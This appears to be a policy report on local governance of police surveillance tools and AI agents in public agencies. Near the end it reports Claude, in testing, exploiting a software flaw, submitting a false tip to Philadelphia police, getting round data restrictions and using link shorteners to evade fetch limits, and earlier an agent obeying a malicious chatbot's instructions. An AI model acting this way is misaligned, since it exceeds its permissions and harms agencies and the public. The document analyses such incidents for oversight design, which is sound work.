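|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Good | Fair, if the agency cooperates | Depends on the agency's reports | The council can ignore it |
| Elected council | Good, with advice | Rarely examined | Mostly when a scandal breaks | The majority may want the tool |
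| Court | Good, if the law sets a standard | Limited | Only what the parties can prove | Slow, and needs someone to sue |
| State official | Limited to state law | Fair | Good, with power to demand records | Usually acts after the harm |
| Seller | Poor | Poor | Good view of use, little reason to report it | Loses money by refusing |
| Outside government | Good | Fair | Poor | Pressure to approve |

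The column for actual practice is the weakest, and the California cases suggest this is because misuse is hard to detect unless someone reviews the records. Most of what anyone learned about misuse of plate readers came from search logs. Oakland's police found the regional centre's searches in an internal audit. Berkeley's police found in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched their data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. Mountain View also had logs, but the searches went unnoticed for more than a year because, according to Berkeley's board, nobody was reviewing them.

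Requiring someone outside the police to read the logs every month would test practice more directly than another hearing on the policy. Berkeley's board proposed a weaker version for itself when it asked for monthly audits and a report of the results. Reading the logs would not catch everything. In San Diego's alleged tracking of an officer, the log might have shown an authorised user who gave an official investigation as the reason, and a reviewer would have had to ask whether the investigation justified the search. That takes more time and courage than counting searches by federal agencies, and it requires a reviewer whom the police department can't overrule.

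## Does waiting do more good than harm?

Appointing a reviewer whom the police can't overrule takes time and money. In the meantime a city either uses the technology without proper oversight or goes without it, and both choices can hurt people. Police who relied on facial recognition without adequate checks have jailed innocent people, while a city that delays using licence plate readers will probably lose some stolen cars that the cameras would have helped recover.

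### Harm before the rules, and after them

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, BridgeDetroit reported. In July 2019 they arrested Michael Oliver after a false match, although his full tattoo sleeves set him apart from the suspect. That year the city's police commissioners approved a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and barred arrests based solely on a match. But in February 2023 the police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

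A stricter rule seems to have worked better. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. The settlement bars police from putting someone in a photo lineup based on a facial recognition match alone, because witnesses tend to pick whoever in the lineup looks most like the suspect. Detroit's searches then fell from about 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, and only one produced a lead.

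Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after false facial recognition matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had counted at least nine by March 2026, so the total depends on which cases each list includes. Both numbers are small compared with the number of searches police must have run, but nobody knows how many there were, and defendants often never learn that software identified them.

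A false match can do severe harm to the person identified. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's image to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Detectives in three counties compared the photos by eye and did not check where she had been. Forbidding Maryland's police to buy the software until they had a policy would not have protected her, because the detectives did not run the search. She needed a rule on what police may do with any match, including one they receive from someone else.

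Courts may supply such a rule. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), from the trade news site ID Tech, describes a Kentucky case. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. He says the detective relied on a face recognition match alone, although department policy allowed matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling may deter other detectives from making such arrests, but it came two years after Osorio's.

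Misuse of plate readers is better documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post investigation, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorised use. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. One police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. She did not feel safe complaining to the police, because he ran the department.

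Flock answers that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Its system was involved in 46 of the Post's cases, or about one for every 3,000 users. But that rate covers only officers who were caught, and few departments were looking for misuse. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, found that most stalking cases surfaced only after victims complained. Since the Post's report in August, more reporters and departments have checked the logs, and dozens more officers have lost their jobs, been suspended or faced charges. The institute's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) now lists 279 incidents, though some are camera errors or data-sharing failures.

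In City Journal, a policy magazine, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams recall that the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which police staff lost their jobs or were suspended for misusing older databases. Some officers would therefore have looked up former partners even without plate readers. But an older database would typically have given them an address, while a plate reader can show which clinic or day care centre someone drove to.

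Better governance would probably have caught many of these officers. In one Missouri city, officers explained 85 per cent of their searches with a single word, and fewer than 3 per cent of searches were tied to a criminal case. An officer in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly gave "la la la la" as the reason for a search, and no one noticed. Flock's new audit tool, which flags suspicious search patterns, led one Georgia department to fire five officers this summer. The tool is optional, but a city could require it, along with a case number for every search, before turning its cameras on, and neither step would take long. Internal review has limits, though. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective, who was assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers, with running 20 improper searches himself.

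### Contracts, habits and consent

Supporters of waiting also argue that tools become hard to remove once police depend on them. San Jose began with four plate readers at one intersection in 2021 and had 474 by April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026). A city can also be left with loan payments for equipment it no longer uses. The San Diego County Grand Jury (2022) found that San Diego installed thousands of "smart" streetlights with cameras, switched the cameras off amid protest, and kept paying about $2.3 million a year on the loan while the equipment sat unused. Writing the rules first would have spared the city at least some of those payments.

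Local governments can reverse early deployments. Santa Clara County, Los Altos Hills and Mountain View all cancelled license plate reader contracts over concerns about abuse, and San Diego dropped its readers last month. Lufkin, Texas, disabled its cameras after prosecutors accused an officer of searching more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew. But these reversals often come only after a scandal, when someone has already been hurt.

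The argument from consent applies even when nobody is hurt. Government Technology reported that San Diego's residents learned years after the city's streetlight project began that the police could use the cameras. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) traces the city's 2022 surveillance ordinance to that controversy. Even if officers had used the cameras flawlessly, residents could fairly object that nobody had asked them.

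However, the public may well say yes if asked. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 46 per cent of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea and 27 per cent thought it was a bad one. People who attend council meetings may not be typical of the public. Consent is a good reason to wait for a public vote, which can take a couple of months, but a weaker reason to wait years after the vote for an office that the council has not funded.

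### What a city gives up

A study of licence plate readers gives an estimate of the harm from waiting. Mourtgos and Adams compared 216 police agencies that had installed Flock's fixed cameras with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the year after the cameras went live, vehicle theft fell about 11 per cent relative to the comparison group. At that rate, a city with 1,000 thefts a year that waited a year would miss the chance to prevent about 110 of them. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research, and that the fall came mainly from places that already had the most car theft.

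The estimate may include the effects of other policing, a weakness its authors partly acknowledge. Arrests for vehicle theft rose by about 16 per cent, but the rise began before the cameras were installed, because departments often buy them as part of a wider push against car theft. The authors argue against a general drop in crime because other property crime did not fall by a similar amount. But a push against car theft would also reduce car theft without affecting burglary. Two older randomised trials avoid this problem and found no fall in theft, but they tested readers mounted on patrol cars. Fixed cameras probably do reduce car theft, perhaps by somewhat less than 11 per cent.

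The evidence on facial recognition is harder to trust. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) compares 268 cities that adopted the technology at different times between 1997 and 2020. Homicide and felony violence fell after adoption, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow. But it is hard to see how facial recognition could have reduced violence that much. Detroit ran 115 searches in 2020, and only three concerned murders, too few to do much to a big city's homicide rate. Police departments that bought the software early may also have been improving their detective work in other ways.

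Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, found a harm instead. Across 1,136 cities in 2016, police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. Both results can be right, since the 2022 study was not limited to violent offences. But it covers a single year, so it is less able to separate the effect of the software from other characteristics of the cities that buy it.

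Taliaferro's undergraduate thesis examines whether crime rose after eight Massachusetts municipalities banned facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. It found no significant change for most crimes. Property damage rose and vehicle theft fell, but a few results like these are expected by chance when testing many kinds of crime, and it is hard to see why a ban would discourage car thieves. The bans also overlapped with the pandemic. The thesis is best read as failing to find a large effect in places that may have rarely used the software.

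There is better evidence from London that the technology finds people. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes six months of fixed cameras in Croydon, ending in March 2026. Officers made 173 arrests, including a man wanted for rape, and the system gave one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. It was useful even under strict rules, with officers building each watch list within 24 hours of an operation and deleting it afterwards.

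The police also credit the pilot with a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime from the same period a year earlier. This claim is much less convincing, because they give no comparison area. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 100 hours of operation over half a year.

### Who bears the cost of delay

A condition lets opponents block a tool without winning a vote against it. They can deny money to the body that must review the tool, then point out that the review has not happened. San Diego came close to this by accident when its ordinance gave a volunteer board and the council one year to deal with all the city's existing technologies. Cities Today also reported a circular problem, in which the board wanted to know more about vendors before advising, but staff needed the council's approval before they could approach vendors.

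The council extended the deadline, StateScoop reported, so the tools kept running without review. A regulator's lack of resources therefore tends to favor old equipment over new. A time limit on the reviewer, like the 30 days that Berkeley gives its board, answers much of the objection. No wording of the rule can force a council to vote, but voters can at least see who is stalling.

Delaying deployment can also shift use to agencies with looser rules, as it did when police in San Francisco and Austin asked neighbouring forces to run face searches. The Michigan State Police can run searches for Detroit under an agreement, and Detroit reports these to its commissioners along with its own. The state police told BridgeDetroit to file a records request for the same figures, then quoted $1,000 to produce them. A rule that treats outside searches as the city's own and requires reports of them keeps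 most of the benefit of waiting.

The objection about poorer places is the hardest to answer. Flock charges around $3,000 a year per camera, so a small town can have ten for $30,000, which would not pay one full-time reviewer. If every town had to hire its own reviewer, large cities would keep their cameras and small towns would go without, including some with serious car theft. Exempting small towns would be worse, because their departments may be the ones where nobody can check the chief. Mourtgos and Adams propose outside audits like those the FBI has long required of police who use its databases, with loss of access as the penalty. Sharing an auditor among many towns would bring the cost of governance down to roughly that of the cameras.

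### A simple model

Simple algebra helps show which of these arguments matters most. Suppose that each month a tool brings benefit *b* and does harm *h* without governance, or a smaller harm *k* with it. The city can deploy now or wait *T* months until governance is ready, and it counts benefits and harms over those *T* months and the *N* months after. Early use has a chance *p* of keeping governance from ever arriving, perhaps because nobody is under pressure to write the rules. A blocked tool has a chance *q* of never being released.

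A city that deploys now gains *b* − *h* a month for the first *T* months. After that its average monthly gain is *b* − *k* − *p*(*h* − *k*), since the extra harm continues with probability *p*. A city that waits gains nothing at first, and then an average of (1 − *q*)(*b* − *k*) a month. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the advantage of deploying now:

(*b* − *h*)*T* + *N*[*q*(*b* − *k*) − *p*(*h* − *k*)]

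The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. In every row, *b* = 10, *k* = 4, *T* = 12 and *N* = 48, and *h* = 14 in all but the last.

| Case | *p* | *q* | First 12 months | Next 48 months | Advantage of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use often prevents governance; blocked tools usually return | 0.4 | 0.2 | −48 | −134.4 | −182.4 |
| Governance usually follows; blocked tools often stay blocked | 0.1 | 0.6 | −48 | +124.8 | +76.8 |
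| As the first row, but *h* = 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +24 | −19.2 | +4.8 |

Most of the result comes from the later months, so the chance of getting stuck matters more than the length of the wait. With *h* = 14, deploying now is better only if *q* exceeds (1 + 10*p*)/6. When *p* is 0.1, *q* must exceed a third, and when *p* is above a half, no value of *q* is high enough. The last row shows how much the result depends on *h*. For plate readers, nobody could have estimated *h* before people began reading the logs.

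The formula assumes that governance reduces harm without reducing the benefit. That fits Croydon but not Detroit, where searches fell by 91 per cent. If rules cut the monthly benefit from 10 to 6 and left *k* at 4, the second row would change from +76.8 to −19.2, because blocking the tool would lose less. If harm under governance exceeded the benefit, blocking the tool permanently would be a gain. The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so enough recovered cars could outweigh Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail. Many people would reject that trade, and for them the formula understates the case for waiting.

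The evidence suggests that *p* is fairly high for police technology. San Francisco still had 31 older technologies without an approved policy more than five years after its law passed. In 2020, California's state auditor reviewed four agencies with plate readers and found that none had ever audited a search. Detroit is a partial counterexample because it did adopt rules, but it adopted the first set only after public criticism and the stricter set only after a lawsuit, seven years after the purchase. The scandals of 2026 may have temporarily lowered *p* for plate readers, because departments now expect reporters to ask for their logs.

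The chance that a blocked tool never returns, *q*, looks lower where a local body can release it. Aaron Peskin, who wrote San Francisco's ordinance, says in American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?* that the city approved more than 100 technologies and "did not turn down one". Departments may have held back proposals they expected to lose, so *q* may still be above zero. Outright bans have also been loosened. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the New Orleans council partly reversed its own by 4 votes to 2, and a Reuters article by Paresh Dave (2022) attributed the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by developers. *q* is much higher when release depends on a distant body with no duty to act, as with Microsoft's wait for a national law that has not come in six years.

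The record for local police tools looks more like the first row than the second. The case for waiting is strongest for facial recognition, where errors have put people in jail and there is little American evidence of a benefit. For plate readers in a city with heavy car theft, a long wait does considerable harm. The most useful safeguards can be put in place quickly, so a short wait seems right, with a named person responsible for ending it.

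### Does a condition get the governance built?

The model assumes that governance will be ready after *T* months if the city waits. That is doubtful unless someone funds it, and San Diego is a discouraging example. In 2022, San Diego's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst warned that the ordinance, which had not yet passed, would require staff time and consultants. The grand jury predicted that the new privacy board would not be running soon.

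San Diego's ordinance took effect in September 2022. In *Support for Establishment of City Data Privacy Analyst Position* (2023), written fourteen months later, the city's Privacy Advisory Board compared the number of data privacy positions in seven California cities. San Diego, with nearly 1.4 million people, had none. Oakland had one, San Francisco had two, and Chula Vista, a fifth of San Diego's size, also had two. The board asked for one analyst to review policies and vendors, but two years later the city still had no paid professional privacy staff. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board (2026) published version 1.0 of a guide to complying with the ordinance three and a half years after it took effect.

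San Francisco's committee had one person working on its ordinance. San Jose had one privacy position in the 2023 comparison but a team of five by 2025. San Jose's two counts may use different definitions, but the city clearly built an office without requiring a council vote on every device. The office did not prevent misuse, however. In September 2026, San Jose's police fired an officer for allegedly using Flock to track a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser.

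These cities are too few to show whether conditions lead places to build governance, and nobody seems to have compared staffing before and after such laws across all the places that have them. The conditions reliably produced paperwork, hearings and volunteer boards. Paid reviewers were rarer, probably because the department that wants the tool doesn't control the budget for reviewers, and the council, which does, can extend the deadline instead of funding them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had better incentives because it had to document safeguards for its own high-impact AI or switch it off, and it controlled the staff who could do the work. It completed the records for 90 uses, though it was judging its own safeguards.

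## What changes when the system is an AI agent?

Plate readers log cars and face-matching software suggests names, so an official can describe either tool in a few pages before anyone uses it. An AI agent is harder to describe in advance because it takes a goal from a user and works out its own steps, using whatever programs, data and accounts it can access.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which determine how much it can do. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person must approve something. The two can vary separately. An agent that can only read files may search them all day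 unsupervised. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser much as a person would, can do nearly anything its user can, but its owner may still make it ask before every step.

### What public agencies let agents do

Singapore's government has described the limits it placed on some of its own agents. In October 2025 GovTech, the agency that builds the country's digital public services, gave its staff two coding agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. It added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. These tools plan a programming task, then write and run code to complete it. At first GovTech limited them to its own employees and to systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The agents could carry out multi-step work in a developer's own environment but could not connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol,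 a common standard for linking agents to outside software.

By the middle of 2026, GovTech was starting a second phase. It planned to include programmers in other agencies, then vendors and contractors, and to let agents connect to approved services, beginning with the design tool Figma. Users can also choose to run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, where it may execute some commands without asking. GovTech allowed this because constant approval requests were tiring the people who answered them. Within about eight months, it had added a new agent and begun to change who could use the agents, what they could connect to and what they could do without permission.

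More sensitive uses were still being tested. Google, GovTech, IMDA and Singapore's cyber security agency tried computer-use agents on three jobs: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for unsafe answers, and helping residents apply for social assistance. In the social assistance tests, the agent included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it should pass on everything it had. In the chatbot tests, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. Newer models may do better, but a department could forbid both behaviours in a written policy and still see them happen without any employee intending to break a rule.

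The federal AI inventories contain much less information about agents in American agencies. Two agencies could describe the same coding assistant identically, even if one required staff to approve every command and the other let the agent run unattended.

### One agent, several legal categories

Suppose a city department buys a general office agent and gives it an employee's access to email, files, a few databases and a web browser. San Francisco's ordinance covers software "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect or process information that someone could link to a person. An office agent isn't designed mainly for that, so the department could probably buy one without an impact report or a vote. The agent could come under the ordinance as software "used" for that purpose once an employee asks it to track somebody. But by then the department already has the agent, so no purchase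 would prompt anyone to seek approval.

The table shows how three sets of rules would apply to different instructions for this hypothetical agent. The Atlanta column is based on the ACLU of Georgia's description of that city's bill, and the last column assumes that a federal agency gave the same instruction.

| Instruction to the agent | San Francisco's definition | Atlanta's tiers | Federal high-impact test |
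|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to emails about park opening hours | Outside | Outside | Not high-impact |
| Trace one person's movements from door logs and camera footage | Inside, because staff are using it to process locations and images | Level III, with a hearing and a council vote | Depends on what officials do with the result |
| Rank housing applicants by need | Probably outside, as work on a routine business database | Level III on a plain reading | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for who gets a home |

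The software, the vendor and the price are the same in every row. To obey the law, an employee typing a request would have to notice that it moved the agent into another category. Seattle's privacy office, which decides what counts as surveillance, received 57 requests for review in one quarter, and a busy employee might give an agent that many instructions in a week.

A use policy has a similar problem. A list of authorised and forbidden uses describes a camera fairly completely, but an agent's policy that authorised "administrative support" would cover almost anything, much as New York's police treated a robot dog as covered by an existing policy. If the policy listed each task instead, a San Francisco department would have to return to the city's supervisors whenever staff found a new one, because the city requires fresh approval for a new purpose.

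Use policies also work by telling people what not to do and punishing those who do it anyway, but nobody can discipline an agent. IMDA therefore prefers technical limits to written instructions, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should not search a database, its owner should remove its access rather than just tell it to stay out, because the agent may lose track of the instruction or an attacker may persuade it to disobey. For a city, the settings on the agent's account matter more than the text the council approves.

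IMDA also advises, as a rule of thumb, that no one give an agent wider permissions than their own. That is sensible, but agencies set those permissions for people working at human speed. A caseworker with access to 10,000 files may open 20 in a day, while an agent on the same account might read all of them overnight. The access log may then show only the caseworker's name. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, but concedes that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. Without separate identities, an auditor investigating something like the alleged tracking of a San Diego officer could not tell whether a person or an agent had decided to run the search.

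Rules that depend on intent are also harder to apply. Berkeley's ban on facial recognition lets police use a match as evidence if nobody "intentionally solicited" it. Suppose a detective asks an agent to find out who is in a photograph, without mentioning facial recognition, and the agent uploads the picture to a public face-search website. The city would probably still have broken its ban on requesting such information, since the agent was working for the detective. But a police lawyer could reasonably argue that no person had solicited a face match.

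### Software that changes after approval

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed, and later gained an agent mode. A customer who approved the original product would not have considered what it could do as an agent. Vendors can add such features under an existing contract. Berkeley's police board objected to a Flock contract that would have let the company upgrade its platform without the city's consent. MSD, the pharmaceutical company, deals with this by confining agent features in purchased software to the vendor's own product by default. A new feature may still misbehave there, but it cannot act across MSD's other systems until someone at MSD allows it.

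An agent's underlying model also changes, and the same instruction can then produce different behaviour. IMDA suggests that organisations define which changes should prompt a new review, including model updates, altered tools and unusual behaviour. A minor change to the instructions might get a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full governance review.

A city with ten agents, each getting a new model four times a year, would face 40 full reviews annually. City approval procedures could not keep up with that many, since San Francisco's supervisors adopted only about 17 surveillance policies a year.

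Coding agents have a smaller version of this problem in their permission settings. Tencent's CodeBuddy, for example, can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a system command can last for the whole project. A user might therefore allow a command that fetches a web page, and the agent might later use a similar command that also writes a file to the computer. Tencent's monitoring can require new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it matches one the user has already allowed. Councils have no equivalent safeguard, because a use policy normally stays in force until someone proposes to change it.

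### Many small steps

The federal test, whether AI output is a principal basis for a decision, is hard to apply to an agent that takes many small steps. Suppose a benefits agency asks an agent to prepare a case. The agent searches the records, opens 12 of the 40 documents it finds, summarises them and drafts a letter refusing the claim. An official reads the summary and signs. Each step looks clerical, and the agency could argue that the official made the decision. But the agent's choice of documents may have settled the outcome, because the summary did not cover the other 28.

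An agency could treat the whole sequence as one output and label the agent high-impact, which seems the better reading. But the official's signature gives the agency an argument against the label. Under the federal personnel office's guidance, that argument depends on whether the official independently reviewed the evidence, which here would mean going through the 28 documents and losing much of the time saved. The label would be much harder to avoid if the agent sent the letter without a signature. A brief human check at the end could therefore help an agency argue that the safeguards don't apply, while doing little for the claimant.

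Small errors can also build up over long sequences of steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent for five steps, 18 per cent for 20 and 40 per cent for 50. Agents notice some of their own mistakes, so the formula may overstate the risk. Still, an agency that tested each step separately could truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy for a system that made a mistake in nearly one in five 20-step tasks. IMDA recommends testing the entire workflow, including which tools the agent uses and in what order, and repeating the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour.

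Its guidance also offers a way to check whether human review is real. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take. Very few rejections, or very quick decisions, may mean that people are approving proposals without reading them or that the agent is usually right, so someone would still need to recheck a sample of cases to tell which.

These measurements would be particularly useful in hiring. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has agents that score and rank candidates, and leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. If a US agency used a similar system, the rejection rate and review times would provide some evidence of whether officials were judging candidates themselves or just accepting the scores.

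### Anchorage's attempt

On 4 November 2026 the Anchorage Assembly, the Alaskan city's elected legislature, voted 11 to 1 to pass an ordinance on police surveillance tools. Hughes (2026), in *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*, lists drones, AI programs and plate readers among the technologies it governs. Including AI programs should make it harder for the police to argue that software without a camera or sensor is not a surveillance tool. An agent bought for general office work could still fall outside the ordinance if nobody regards it as a surveillance tool.

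The duties are more important than the list. According to Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026), the police must have written policies on who may use the tools and how long they keep the data. The Assembly must approve any contract that would materially expand surveillance capability. That wording suits agents better than San Francisco's definition because it depends on what the police gain, not on what the vendor designed the product for. However, it applies only when there is a contract to approve. In 2025, Anchorage signed a five-year deal with Axon worth about $11.8 million, including a crime centre that can take up to 750 camera feeds. If a routine update from Axon added an agent that could search all those feeds, the police would gain much more capability, possibly without a new contract for the Assembly to consider.

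Two other provisions deal partly with changing software. The police chief can alter the detailed rules without a vote but must inform the Assembly first. This is fast enough to keep pace with updates, but it leaves the police judging their own rules. In October the Assembly also made it easier to suspend a surveillance tool, so members need not rely entirely on their initial judgment of it. The required annual report is less helpful for agents, because counts of plate reader hits, the arrests tied to them and the investigations that used them would not show what an AI program had done on its own.

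The longest argument that night was about searching data the police already hold. Daniel Volland, the Assembly's vice chair, proposed requiring a warrant, probable cause or an emergency before police search plate reader records. He cited a recent case in which a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that a deputy had violated the Constitution by searching about a month of stored records from several states without a warrant. Eva Gardner, the city's lawyer, called the ruling an outlier and pointed out that Anchorage's readers are only on patrol cars and do not share data with other systems. The amendment failed 5–7.

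Gardner also argued that the readers capture only what an officer on patrol could already see, just faster. That is a fair defence of a camera that keeps its records for 14 days, but a weaker one for an agent, because much of an agent's intrusiveness comes from its speed. Keith McCormick, who supported the amendment, cited an Alaska case in which, by his account, the court held that watching a person can violate privacy once the separate details form a "mosaic" of that person's life. An agent with permission to read plate records, camera footage and case files could assemble such a mosaic in one request without collecting anything new. Anchorage's ordinance does not require a warrant for the plate reader part of that search, and approving each tool separately would not amount to deciding whether an agent may combine them.

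### Effects on agencies that approved nothing

These rules all apply to the body that uses a system, but an agent can also affect public bodies with no connection to it. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its model Claude took during testing and work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

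According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model sent a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

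Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check the company's assessment of its own product, because it withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia test was also unusual, since few office workers would tell an agent to make up tasks for random web pages. The report therefore gives little idea of how often an agent in ordinary use would do something similar.

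Claude's tip to Philadelphia's police shows the limits of a rule on deployment. The police could receive it without buying or using Claude, and even the strictest surveillance ordinance in the country would not have stopped it. When Austin's police got round their city's ban, an officer had to email a neighbouring department, but in this case nobody on either side decided to contact the police. Anthropic was only testing the model, so even a rule requiring the company to seek approval before selling it would have applied too late.

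The link-shortening cases also complicate the advice to rely on technical limits. Anthropic had limited what the fetch tool could reach, but Claude found another route through the tool. A technical limit is better than an instruction only if it closes every route. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA suggests testing the controls before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

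*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents. That was a sensible precaution for testing, but it did not restrict the agents that customers run. Prokerala also reported a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Both measures concern developers, so an agency deploying an agent would still have to set its own limits.

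### Does official guidance make use conditional?

Singapore's digital development minister launched the agent guidance on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised the guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers limits on what an agent can reach, human approval at important points, testing and monitoring, and information for users. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

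The guidance is therefore not a readiness condition. It describes in detail what should exist, mostly as things that organisations "should consider", but blocks nothing if those things are missing. It sets no deadline and lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It comes closest to a prohibition in its advice on OpenClaw, which had few security controls at launch. IMDA recommends against using OpenClaw unmodified in mission-critical settings, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

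One recommendation resembles a readiness condition, but for single actions instead of whole systems. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because the human supervisor is unreachable, or when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Berkeley's law similarly keeps equipment off until the council votes, but an agent can continue the rest of its work while one action waits. IMDA also suggests that people approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment.

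Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, has tried to sort actions in this way for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Complete the request without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
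| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releasing software to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gave no error rates, so the example shows that the sorting is workable but not that it is safe. The first row is also riskier than it looks. An engineer can reverse a password reset, but somebody who tricked the agent into granting one may already have copied the files.

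The sanction in the US federal memo applies to an AI agent only if the agency accepts that the agent is high-impact. Singapore's guidance describes agents much better but has no sanction of its own.

GovTech nevertheless blocked its coding agents from connecting to outside services until it had tested its controls with simulated attacks and begun building central logging and a process for approving connections. It has since simplified the approval process to make the agents easier for developers to adopt. GovTech designed the controls, judged when they were good enough and decided which ones to loosen.

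## How could a condition for agents in public agencies be written?

A city could loosen an agent's limits in stages, as GovTech did, but give the decision to someone other than the office that wants the agent.

Suppose a city of 200,000 people runs its own rent relief fund. Its benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month and wants an agent that reads them, asks applicants for missing documents and decides claims. An office that handled federal benefits would also have to follow federal programme rules. Surveillance ordinances and use policies are a poor fit for such an agent. But the city's IT department controls what the agent's account can open, change and send, so the city can attach a readiness condition to those permissions.

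### Permissions in three stages

The central sentence of the condition could read, "The IT department shall give an agent a permission only while a written approval for that permission is in force." The rest would set out how the office gets and loses each approval.

| | Drafting | Reversible actions | Binding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read applications and draft letters for staff to send | Ask for missing documents, book appointments, extend deadlines | Approve or refuse claims |
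| Evidence | A separate login, a log that lets an outsider reconstruct a case, a named manager and a named log reader | Three months of drafting logs, mistakes in no more than 2% of 400 past claims, proof that staff can undo each action | Three more months of logs, a low rate of wrongful refusals on past claims, a tested appeal route |
| Judge | The city's privacy officer | A reviewer from outside the city | The outside reviewer checks the evidence, then the council votes |
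| Deadline | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days for the reviewer, then 90 for the council |
| If nobody decides | The agent may draft for six months, then loses access | The agent only drafts | Caseworkers keep deciding |
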